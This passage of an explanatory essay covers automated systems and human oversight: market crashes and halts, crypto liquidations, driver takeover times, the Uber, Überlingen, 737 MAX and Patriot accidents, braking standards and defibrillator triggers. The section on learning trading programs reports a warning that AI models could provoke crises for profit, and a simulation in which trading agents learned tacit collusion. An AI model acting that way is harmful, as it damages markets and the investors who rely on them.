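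Their model explains the change by crowding. Each trader, human or machine, looks at the last *m* price movements and follows one of a limited number of strategies. In the model,

crowding ratio = number of strategies ÷ number of traders = 2^(*m*+1) ÷ *N*

If the ratio of strategies to traders is above 1, traders spread out among many strategies and their orders largely cancel. If it is below 1, groups of traders unintentionally do the same thing at once. For example, 100 traders with a memory of three price movements have only 16 strategies, or about six traders for each. Typical price swings then grow in proportion to the number of traders instead of its square root. Very fast programs have to be simple and use little past information, so Johnson and his colleagues expect this crowding at timescales below human reaction time.

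But the data didn't identify who traded, as they acknowledge, and a fast price move doesn't imply a fast decision. A person can spend all morning deciding to sell, and an exchange can still execute the order in milliseconds. Golub and his colleagues blame particular orders and the rules behind them. They examined 5,140 events from four volatile months and traced 68% to intermarket sweep orders. US rules generally protect the best price displayed on each exchange. A trader using a sweep order takes those best prices everywhere and sends the rest of the order to one exchange. There, it can trade at worse and worse prices even though better ones are available elsewhere. In one 2008 case, 57 of 58 trades were marked as sweep orders as Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 0.4 s and immediately recovered.

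In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) point instead to moments when few people are offering to trade. They found 526 events in 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 444 of the 2021 events came from American Airlines stock on a single day. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, and the largest jumps often involved little trading. A person or a machine can leave such a gap by cancelling an order, so on this account it matters little which is trading. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) suggests that events may also occur when price reports delayed by different amounts arrive in bunches and set off many programs at once.

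The explanations based on sweep orders and thin trading are compatible, since a sweep does the most damage when few offers remain. The evidence for thin trading is somewhat better because it comes from several separate years, whereas the evidence for sweep orders comes from months that Golub and his colleagues chose for their many crashes. The theory of an all-machine market may still describe some events, but testing it requires data on who placed each order.

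### Price bands, halts and kill switches

After 2010, US regulators added limits that apply to everyone. For most large companies, a share may not trade more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. When the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13% and ends for the day at 20%.

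The bands can block an absurd price within microseconds, but they do little about the sub-second crashes. The average move in Golub and his colleagues' sample lasted 0.4 s and was 2.45%, well inside a 5% band. The events Henrichs and his colleagues studied all happened after the bands began to take effect. Many occurred just after the close at 4 p.m., when the bands no longer apply.

A kill switch cancels one firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. EU rules require firms that use trading algorithms to have one. It would have helped Knight, whose staff needed a way to stop the router without understanding the fault. But if a person has to press the switch, the loss keeps growing until they do.

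Halts may also cause some of the selling they are meant to stop. An investor who needs cash and expects the market to close when it has fallen 7% has good reason to sell when it has fallen 6%. If enough people do this, their selling pushes prices towards the threshold, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen in a model with rational traders. Prices in the model become more volatile near the threshold, and a halt becomes more likely.

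China's experience in January 2016 looks like an example. Its new system paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. On 7 January, the market reached the second threshold within about two minutes of reopening from the first pause. Regulators suspended the system after four days. But investors were already alarmed about the economy and the currency, so the halts don't fully explain the fall.

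US experience is more encouraging. The market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, and an industry working group concluded that it had calmed trading without doing harm, though the exchanges had an interest in that conclusion. The US thresholds are also further apart than China's were. After the first halt, Chinese investors were only two percentage points from losing access to the market for the rest of the day (5% to 7%), compared with 13 points for American investors (7% to 20%).

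Halting trading in one share can disturb trading in others. On 24 August 2015, price bands led to 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders normally keep the price of an exchange-traded fund in line with the shares it owns by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this safely when trading in either stops, and that day some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

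### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, a US announcement of new tariffs on Chinese goods set off the largest wave of forced sales in cryptocurrency's history. Automatic risk limits triggered the sales, which *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) puts at over $19 billion of positions in 24 hours.

Most of these positions were perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. A trader can take a position much larger than the deposit behind it. With a $1,000 deposit on a $10,000 position, a 10% fall wipes out the deposit. The exchange therefore automatically closes, or liquidates, the position before the losses exceed the deposit. A conventional broker can sometimes collect the debt from a customer later. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that this is often impossible when the customer is an anonymous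 digital wallet, so a rule has to restore the exchange's solvency immediately.

Liquidating a position that gains from rising prices means selling, which can lower the price and trigger more liquidations. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, describes the feedback with a branching ratio:

branching ratio λ = price fall per dollar sold × forced sales per unit of price fall

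total forced sales = initial forced sales ÷ (1 − λ)

Suppose selling $100 million lowers the price by 1%, and a 1% fall forces another $12 million of sales. Then λ is 0.12 and sales total about $114 million. If the same fall forced $90 million of sales, λ would be 0.9 and sales would total $1 billion. If λ is 1 or more, each round of sales is at least as large as the last.

Garcia Seuma measured this ratio on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every trade. The ratio stayed at or below 0.2 in every period studied. Forced sales on the open market came to $644 million in the first half hour and $733 million in total, which implies a ratio of about 0.12. The figures appear to cover only Bitcoin, although smaller coins also had heavy losses.

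This evidence suggests that the forced sales triggered very little further forced selling. The second estimate is weaker than it looks, however, because it counts everything in the first half hour as the initial shock, including any feedback. Programs can go through many rounds of selling in that time. The direct measurement of λ avoids this problem, but it averages over periods in which conditions changed drastically.

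The exchange also had a reserve fund that kept some forced sales off the market. The fund absorbed 63% of the positions by value instead of selling them to other traders. In the worst minute, exchange rules forced the sale of $641 million, of which the fund absorbed $576 million. Without the fund, traders would have faced about ten times as much forced selling in that minute. Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without such a fund would have a higher branching ratio, which is plausible but untested.

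When a fund can't cover the losses, the exchange can use auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders on the winning side. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts about $2.05 billion of such closures on Hyperliquid, concentrated in five minutes. This kept the exchange solvent, but at the expense of customers who had made no mistake. For example, if a trader held one coin and had bet against another to offset the risk, closing the bet left them with a falling coin and no protection.

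No one yet knows whether the limits deepened the fall across the whole market. Traders quickly buy a coin where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which keeps prices similar across exchanges, so liquidations on one exchange can trigger more on another. Garcia Seuma's measurement does not capture this effect. The largest exchange, Binance, no longer publishes its individual liquidations, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026). *Autodeleveraging* (2025) finds little formal research on how these exchanges behave when traders have borrowed heavily.

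A limit can act on the wrong information, as happened at Binance. It valued some customers' deposits at the prices on its own exchange, and when those prices briefly collapsed there, customers lost positions that the deposits would otherwise have covered. Binance later paid $283 million in compensation. Using prices from several exchanges would have made the limit less likely to trigger wrongly, without loosening it.

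### Trading programs that learn

AI trading agents could make crowding worse. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms relying on similar AI models might take similar positions and sell them at the same time. It also said a model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The Bank did not report having seen either happen.

Many firms still have ordinary controls to improve first. In August 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority reviewed controls on algorithmic trading and found shortcomings in how some firms tested and documented those controls. These shortcomings were also among Knight's failings 13 years earlier, and firms can fix them without any advance in AI.

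Learning programs can also cause a kind of harm that a cap on each firm would miss. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji put several trading programs into a simulated market and let each learn by trial and error how to make money. Without communicating or being told to cooperate, the programs learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which kept their profits high and made prices less informative.

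A limit on order size or total exposure wouldn't catch this kind of collusion, because each program was trading less than expected. A regulator would have to compare several firms' behaviour over time. People could do this at their own pace, since the harm builds up over many trades. The experiment used simple learning programs in an artificial market, so it doesn't show that real trading agents collude.

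## Do human supervisors help? Cars, aircraft and air defence

Knight's staff had 45 minutes to stop a faulty router. Someone supervising a self-driving car or a missile battery may have a few seconds, and there is often only one action to stop. Whether that person makes the system safer depends partly on how alert they are and partly on which other protections the designers left out because they expected someone to step in.

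### How quickly drivers take over

A conditionally automated car lets the driver read or watch a film while it drives, but it can signal the driver to take over. Researchers usually study these takeovers in a simulator, where the participant does another task until an alarm sounds or a hazard appears. They measure the time from then until the participant brakes, steers or presses a button.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 group averages had a mean of 2.72 s and ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so it had no reason to hurry. The average was 2.25 s in the most urgent situations, typically with a collision no more than 8 s away, and 3.95 s when there was little urgency. Drivers with time to spare apparently use it to check their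 mirrors and adjust their seating position, so a long takeover time doesn't always mean that the driver couldn't have reacted faster.

Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 s to takeover time in studies that compared drivers with and without one. The estimate falls to about 0.6 s in a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the experiments. Watching something hands-free added only 0.29 s, which suggests that much of the delay comes from putting the device down and moving the hands to the wheel. Drivers were also 1 s faster the second time they took over. Most of the studies tested each person more than once, so the overall average is probably too short for a driver who hasn't had to take over for months.

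Drivers responded 1.41 s sooner to an audible or vibrating alarm than to a purely visual one, although few studies tested this. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving at SAE levels 2 and 3 to manual control*, which covers 51 studies, also finds that alerts greatly shorten takeover times. Zhang and colleagues found that other vehicles nearby added about half a second to takeover times, while the 51-study review found faster takeovers as traffic increased. Both findings could be right if busy roads give drivers more to check but also make them hurry.

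These averages don't measure how often drivers fail to take over. As Zhang and colleagues point out, crashes depend on the slowest responses, and the averages left out participants who never responded. Nearly all the studies took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Some drivers also responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously in their hurry.

### The ten-second rule

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's attention, gives drivers far longer than the average takeover time. After asking the driver to take over, the car must make its warning more insistent within 4 s and must normally keep driving for at least 10 s before it begins to stop by itself. The original rule applied only up to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021).

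Ten seconds divided by 2.72 s gives a deadline ratio of 3.7, but the slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed nearly 26 s, for a ratio of about 0.4. The regulation therefore doesn't depend on the driver responding. If nobody takes over, the car slows down and stops with its hazard lights on. That is a reasonable default state in a traffic jam, though less so on a fast motorway.

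The rule leaves the driver only the decisions that can wait, so the ten-second period doesn't apply to sudden hazards. At 130 km/h a car travels 361 m in ten seconds, and its sensors can't always detect hazards that far ahead. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver, and after a severe fault it may begin stopping at once.

Cars with driver assistance steer and brake, but the driver has to watch the road throughout, and no ten-second period applies. The UN rules on these systems, as published by EUR-Lex, leave responsibility with the driver. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed them in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*,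 but warned regulators not to underestimate the demands on people who have to supervise such systems.

### Complacency

Supervising an automated system is demanding because almost nothing happens. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency, which means checking the system too little and so missing its failures, occurred mainly when other tasks competed for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and practice alone didn't overcome it. They also examined automation bias, in which people follow a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, and concluded that training and instructions couldn't prevent it.

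The best-known experiment is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They caught only about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four fifths when it varied. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the faults.

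People can monitor a machine, but they tend to stop when it seems dependable and they have something else to do. More reliable automation therefore makes them worse supervisors. If a car's system fails once in 10,000 hours and its owner drives 400 hours a year, the owner will wait an average of 25 years for the first failure.

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. Someone with several instruments to watch must sometimes look away from each one, so they will miss something even with the best possible schedule of glances. This distinction matters for deciding whether to blame the supervisor, but it makes little difference to an engineer who needs to know how many failures a supervisor will catch.

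### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental driving system and put one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

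| Time before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | – | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2–1.5 s | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for 1 s | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
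| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but she had no signal that the delay had begun. The alert came 0.2 s before impact, about the time a person needs to press a button when a light appears.

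Even without the delay, the impact speed would have fallen only from 63 km/h to about 56 km/h, because Uber limited how hard the software could brake. Based on the recorded speeds, the car needed to slow at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in time after predicting the collision. Its brakes could manage about 9 m/s², but Uber allowed the software only 7 m/s² and let it increase braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. The system wasn't designed to brake hard if that would only reduce the severity of a crash it couldn't avoid.

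The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes weren't designed to prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. In 17 of them, its system avoided the collision by slowing the car enough for her to get past, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo was testing its own product, but in an independent British test on a closed track, the car also avoided a dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies so that both systems could run together.

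The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to start responding. For someone who reacts to a surprise in 1.5 s, that is a deadline ratio of 1.3 to 2.7, so Uber's plan could have worked with an alert driver. But Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from each test car. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

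Uber's design relied on the operator alone, but a system is much safer when the operator adds to the other protections instead of replacing them. Suppose emergency braking prevents 85% of crashes like this one, as in Volvo's simulation. An operator who watches the road 66% of the time, and reacts in time in 90% of those cases, prevents 59%. If the braking and the operator fail independently, together they prevent 94%.

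Prosecutors pursued only the operator, Vasquez, whom they charged with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the evidence, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The company had settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

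### Überlingen: a person contradicts the machine

Pilots and air traffic controllers are highly trained and usually attentive, but pilots can still follow a human instruction over a correct automatic warning. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had TCAS, a system that exchanges signals between two aircraft on a collision course to coordinate which should climb and which should descend. It gives the pilots instructions, but they fly the manoeuvre themselves.

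According to the German investigators' 2004 report, a controller in Zurich noticed the danger late, and 43 s before the collision he told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the same crew to climb and the cargo plane to descend. The cargo crew obeyed TCAS, but the Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft therefore descended towards each other.

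The controller had been working alone at two workstations while maintenance disabled his telephone lines and a visual collision warning. If he had seen the conflict a minute or two earlier, he could have separated the aircraft before TCAS needed to act. After TCAS had acted, his instruction could only undo the coordination between the two TCAS units.

The Russian airline's manuals were unclear about which instruction took priority. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft the year before. After Überlingen, international rules stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise. Pilots still have to carry out the manoeuvre, and the system allows them about 5 s to begin. That is enough time to follow the instruction, but not to find the other aircraft at night and plan a better escape.

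### The 737 MAX: people have to correct the machine

Always obeying the machine would not have helped on the Boeing 737 MAX, because the automation was wrong. Boeing had added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the aircraft pitched too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

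Boeing's safety analysis relied on the pilots to counter a faulty activation. According to a US House committee's investigation, published in 2020, the analysis assumed that they would respond correctly within about 4 s. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 s in a simulator in 2012, with a result he considered catastrophic. If the effective deadline is 10 s, the ratio of deadline to response time is a comfortable 2.5 for the assumed response but below 1 for the test pilot's.

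Pilots on a real flight had a harder job than Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS suggested. The false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. In 2019, the NTSB found that the tests hadn't included these other alerts. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had to diagnose a system they had probably never heard of. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting it until he handed the controls to his co-pilot, who didn't correct it enough.

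The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high reading, and it can't push the nose down further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the column. Boeing also improved training, but the main changes were the sensor check and the limits, which work even if the pilot takes more than 4 s to respond.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Air defence crews face both problems, since they may have to overrule the machine or trust it despite their own doubts. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery mistook a British Tornado for a radar-homing missile and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriots killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

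In the Tornado case, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry. That was too little time to identify the object. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew couldn't easily check with other units. The Tornado's identification signal probably wasn't working. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The inquiry also found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and included too little on spotting false alarms.

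The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks the Patriot was designed for. In Iraq, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have reported about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and operators who trusted every report would have been wrong nearly half the time.

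The board recommended more operator involvement, supported by different software, displays and training. An extra person to approve each shot would have made little difference, because the crew that shot down the Tornado could already decide whether to fire but lacked independent evidence that the software was wrong.

People can also make mistakes when they don't defer to the computer. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after takeoff, killing 290 people. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing. The captain himself decided to fire, during a gunfight with Iranian boats.

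### Directive 3000.09

US policy allows some defensive weapons to fire without approval for each shot. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012, revised January 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field.

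The directive exempts certain operator-supervised weapons from that senior review. These weapons may select and attack objects, such as incoming missiles, to defend a staffed base or vehicle against attacks that are time-critical or would overwhelm the defences by numbers. The 2023 version extends the exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. None of these exemptions covers choosing people as targets.

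Supervision here means that an operator can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if a fast weapon fires its first shot before anyone can stop it. The directive therefore permits a task with a deadline ratio below 1, provided that the weapon stays within a defined role and is supervised in this way.

The 2023 version was still current in February 2026, when OpenAI's published contract terms with the department cited it. Because it is department policy rather than law, the department can change it without a vote in Congress. A 2023 law requires the department to tell congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change.

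### Switching off, setting modes and noticing patterns

A supervisor who is too slow to stop a single automated action may still be able to stop it from repeating. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft and had the same fault. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they recognised that the nose kept dropping, switched off the electric motor that MCAS controlled, and landed safely. They had minutes rather than seconds to respond and didn't need to know that MCAS existed. But their written report left out the shaking control column and the switch they had used, so the next crew didn't learn what had worked.

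People also have more time when they choose the machine's mode, because they do it before the emergency. This works only if they know which mode the machine is in. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that after the Tornado shootdown, US commanders took Patriots off automatic firing by keeping their launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared on 2 April, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The software was still set to fire automatically, so once the launchers were ready, it launched the missiles that hit the F/A-18.

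Some faults are visible long before they cause an accident. The Defense Science Board noted that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises. Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered this, but the software was still not designed to account for it. In both cases people had months to act on what they had noticed, so they did not need fast reactions.

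Switching off an automated system helps only if people can manage the situation that remains. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots disabled MCAS by switching off the electric motor it used, as Boeing had advised after the Lion Air crash. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the manual wheel too hard to turn, and they couldn't raise the nose enough. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed less than a minute later.

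## Wrong action or no action? Brakes, heart devices and power grids

When no supervisor can correct a machine in time, the mistakes it makes depend on the threshold for action that people set beforehand. A car that brakes at the slightest sign of an obstacle will sometimes stop for a shadow. Raising the threshold reduces these false stops but, with the same sensors, makes the car more likely to hit a pedestrian.

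### Where to set the trigger

The comparison of losses from the case for autonomous agents also shows where to set the trigger. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *F* the cost of a false activation and *M* the cost of a missed one, acting is better when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false activation does 1 unit of harm and a missed one does 199, the threshold probability for acting is 1/200, or 0.5%. This assumes that acting prevents all 199 units. If braking prevented only half of them, the threshold would be about 1%.

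With a threshold this low, most activations can be false alarms even when the system is working well. Suppose a car meets 10,000 situations that might call for braking, and only one is a real danger. If its system detects 99% of real dangers and brakes in 0.1% of harmless situations, it will brake about ten times for harmless situations and at most once for a real danger.

| | Average number that occur | Average number in which the car brakes |
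|---|---|---|
| Real dangers | 1 | 0.99 |
| Harmless situations | 9,999 | 10 |

Only 9% of activations (0.99 of about 11) are warranted. Real danger is so rare that even a tiny error rate in harmless situations causes more activations than the danger does, which statisticians call the base-rate effect.

On these figures, the system is still well worth having. Without it, the average loss is 199 units per 10,000 situations. With it, the loss is about 12 units, 10 from false activations and about 2 from misses. The false activation rate would have to reach almost 2% before the system did more harm than good. But the driver experiences ten pointless stops for each useful one and may switch the system off, as fighter pilots did with their early ground warnings, so a sensible estimate of *F* includes that risk.

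The rule also shows how strong the evidence must be. A sensor reading justifies braking if it is at least *k* times as likely in a real danger as in a harmless situation, where

*k* = (harmless situations ÷ real dangers) × (*F* ÷ *M*)

In the example, *k* is about 50. Near a school, where perhaps one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, *k* falls to 5. The best trigger therefore depends on where the car is, even if the sensors and the consequences of each error stay the same.

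### Automatic emergency braking

Car makers have already set this trigger for millions of vehicles. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* combined manufacturers' equipment records with police crash reports, covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. MITRE is a non-profit research group that works with the car makers on these studies. Cars with emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes (MITRE, 2025), and the reduction grew from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models. Systems also designed to detect pedestrians and cyclists reduced frontal crashes with them by only 9%. Pedestrians are harder to detect than cars, particularly at night, and often appear with little warning.

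Police reports are a poor guide to false activations, because a car that brakes for a shadow and then drives on leaves no record. In May 2023, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks. According to *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, there were 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road, and some trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. Other truckers blamed false braking on the shadows of overpasses and on guardrails on bends. The investigation was still open in November 2026. An error rate can't be calculated from the 18 complaints, because nobody knows how many false activations went unreported or how often the trucks braked correctly.

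### The US braking standard

In May 2024, NHTSA issued a standard that requires automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires the system to work at up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and 73 km/h for pedestrians. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the target. Only two tests check for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other it drives between parked cars. Manufacturers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off.

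Car makers object that a car can avoid all contact only by braking early, when the danger is less certain. By the earlier braking formula, a car that slows at 8 m/s² must reach full braking 0.9 s before it would hit a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h, and 1.7 s before at 100 km/h. A driver who plans to change lanes may still be heading straight for the obstacle 1.7 s before reaching it. Toyota argued that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do, and Volkswagen argued that a pedestrian may step out of the way on their own. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's trade group, calculated that one pedestrian test requires a response within 0.35 s. The group fears that drivers behind will not react that fast and will hit the braking car.

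NHTSA replied that the companies had no data showing that false braking would become more common. NHTSA had no such data either, and its own analysis assumed that the rate would stay the same. It added that the standard's estimated benefits are 17 to 21 times its costs, which leaves plenty of room for error. But that ratio covers the whole standard, and the companies disputed only the last step, from allowing a low-speed bump to requiring no contact.

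NHTSA estimated that allowing contact with pedestrians at low speeds, as Volkswagen and Toyota requested, would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 moderate ones, 3 serious ones and 1 death a year, at a cost of $179.1 million. If we assume that each rear-end crash caused by false braking costs $20,000, about 9,000 extra crashes a year would cancel out the benefit of prohibiting contact. Nobody knows whether the prohibition would cause more or fewer than that.

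Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, and may get longer. The Alliance challenged the standard in court in January 2025, but the case has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers to September 2031. Its press release is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the proposal.

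In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. This is compatible with the large fall in crashes, because a system can prevent half of all rear-end crashes and still fail a test that allows no contact. In 2024, NHTSA called the standard practicable, partly because one test car avoided contact in nearly every scenario. The agency is now asking for data on false braking, which it should have before deciding how strict the tests need to be. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group that considers the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

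### Implantable defibrillators

Doctors have tested the triggers for their devices far more rigorously than car makers have. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a device in the chest that can shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. In the worst such rhythm, ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping. The patient usually loses consciousness within seconds and an ambulance takes minutes, so the device has to act alone.

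An implantable defibrillator's basic trigger is a heart rate that stays above a set level for a set time, according to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*. At 200 beats a minute, beats are 0.3 s apart, so a device that requires 18 fast beats waits at least 5.4 s and one that requires 30 waits at least 9 s. Many devices also try to interrupt the rhythm with a burst of rapid pacing before giving a shock.

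A fast heartbeat can also start in the upper chambers, where it is rarely an immediate threat to life. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* reports that such rhythms accounted for more than 80% of inappropriate shocks in patients from an earlier trial, MADIT II. Patients who received inappropriate shocks had twice the risk of death. The shocks may have harmed the heart, but sicker patients are probably also more likely to have these rhythms.

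A shock can be unnecessary even when the device has identified the rhythm correctly, because some dangerous rhythms stop by themselves. The *p* in the activation rule is therefore the probability that the patient will be harmed without a shock, which is lower than the probability that the rhythm is dangerous.

Doctors originally programmed these devices to act quickly and at fairly low heart rates. They knew this caused more inappropriate shocks, but they believed that any delay could be fatal, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*. In the rule's terms, they thought *M* was enormous and *F* was small.

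MADIT-RIT, a trial published in 2012, tested that belief. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming the device and followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

| Group | When treatment began | Rate of first inappropriate treatment, relative to conventional | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 s at 170–199 beats a minute, or 1 s at 200 or more | 1 | 34 of 514 |
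| Higher trigger rate | After 2.5 s at 200 or more | 0.21 | 16 of 500 |
| Longer delay | After 60 s at 170–199, 12 s at 200–249, or 2.5 s at 250 or more | 0.24 | 21 of 486 |

Both changes cut inappropriate treatment by more than three quarters. Raising the trigger rate also reduced the risk of death by 55%. The longer delay reduced it by 44%, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Only 71 patients died in the whole trial, so the size of either effect is uncertain, and the trial didn't establish why fewer patients died. The results are still good reason to think that doctors had underestimated the harm of unneeded treatment.

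Patients with higher trigger rates did not faint significantly more often either. In another trial, ADVANCE III, devices that waited for 30 fast beats out of 40 instead of 18 out of 24 gave fewer inappropriate shocks, also without more fainting. The deadline for treatment was longer than doctors had assumed. Waiting gave many rhythms time to stop by themselves, so the remaining cases were more likely to need treatment.

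Inappropriate shocks are now fairly rare. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* reports that they affect 7% of patients over four years with modern programming. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices acted only above 220 beats a minute. Each year, 3.5% of them received appropriate treatment and 2% received inappropriate treatment, and no deaths were attributable to the high threshold. Even with such cautious settings, more than a third of the treatments were probably mistakes, which is another example of the base-rate effect.

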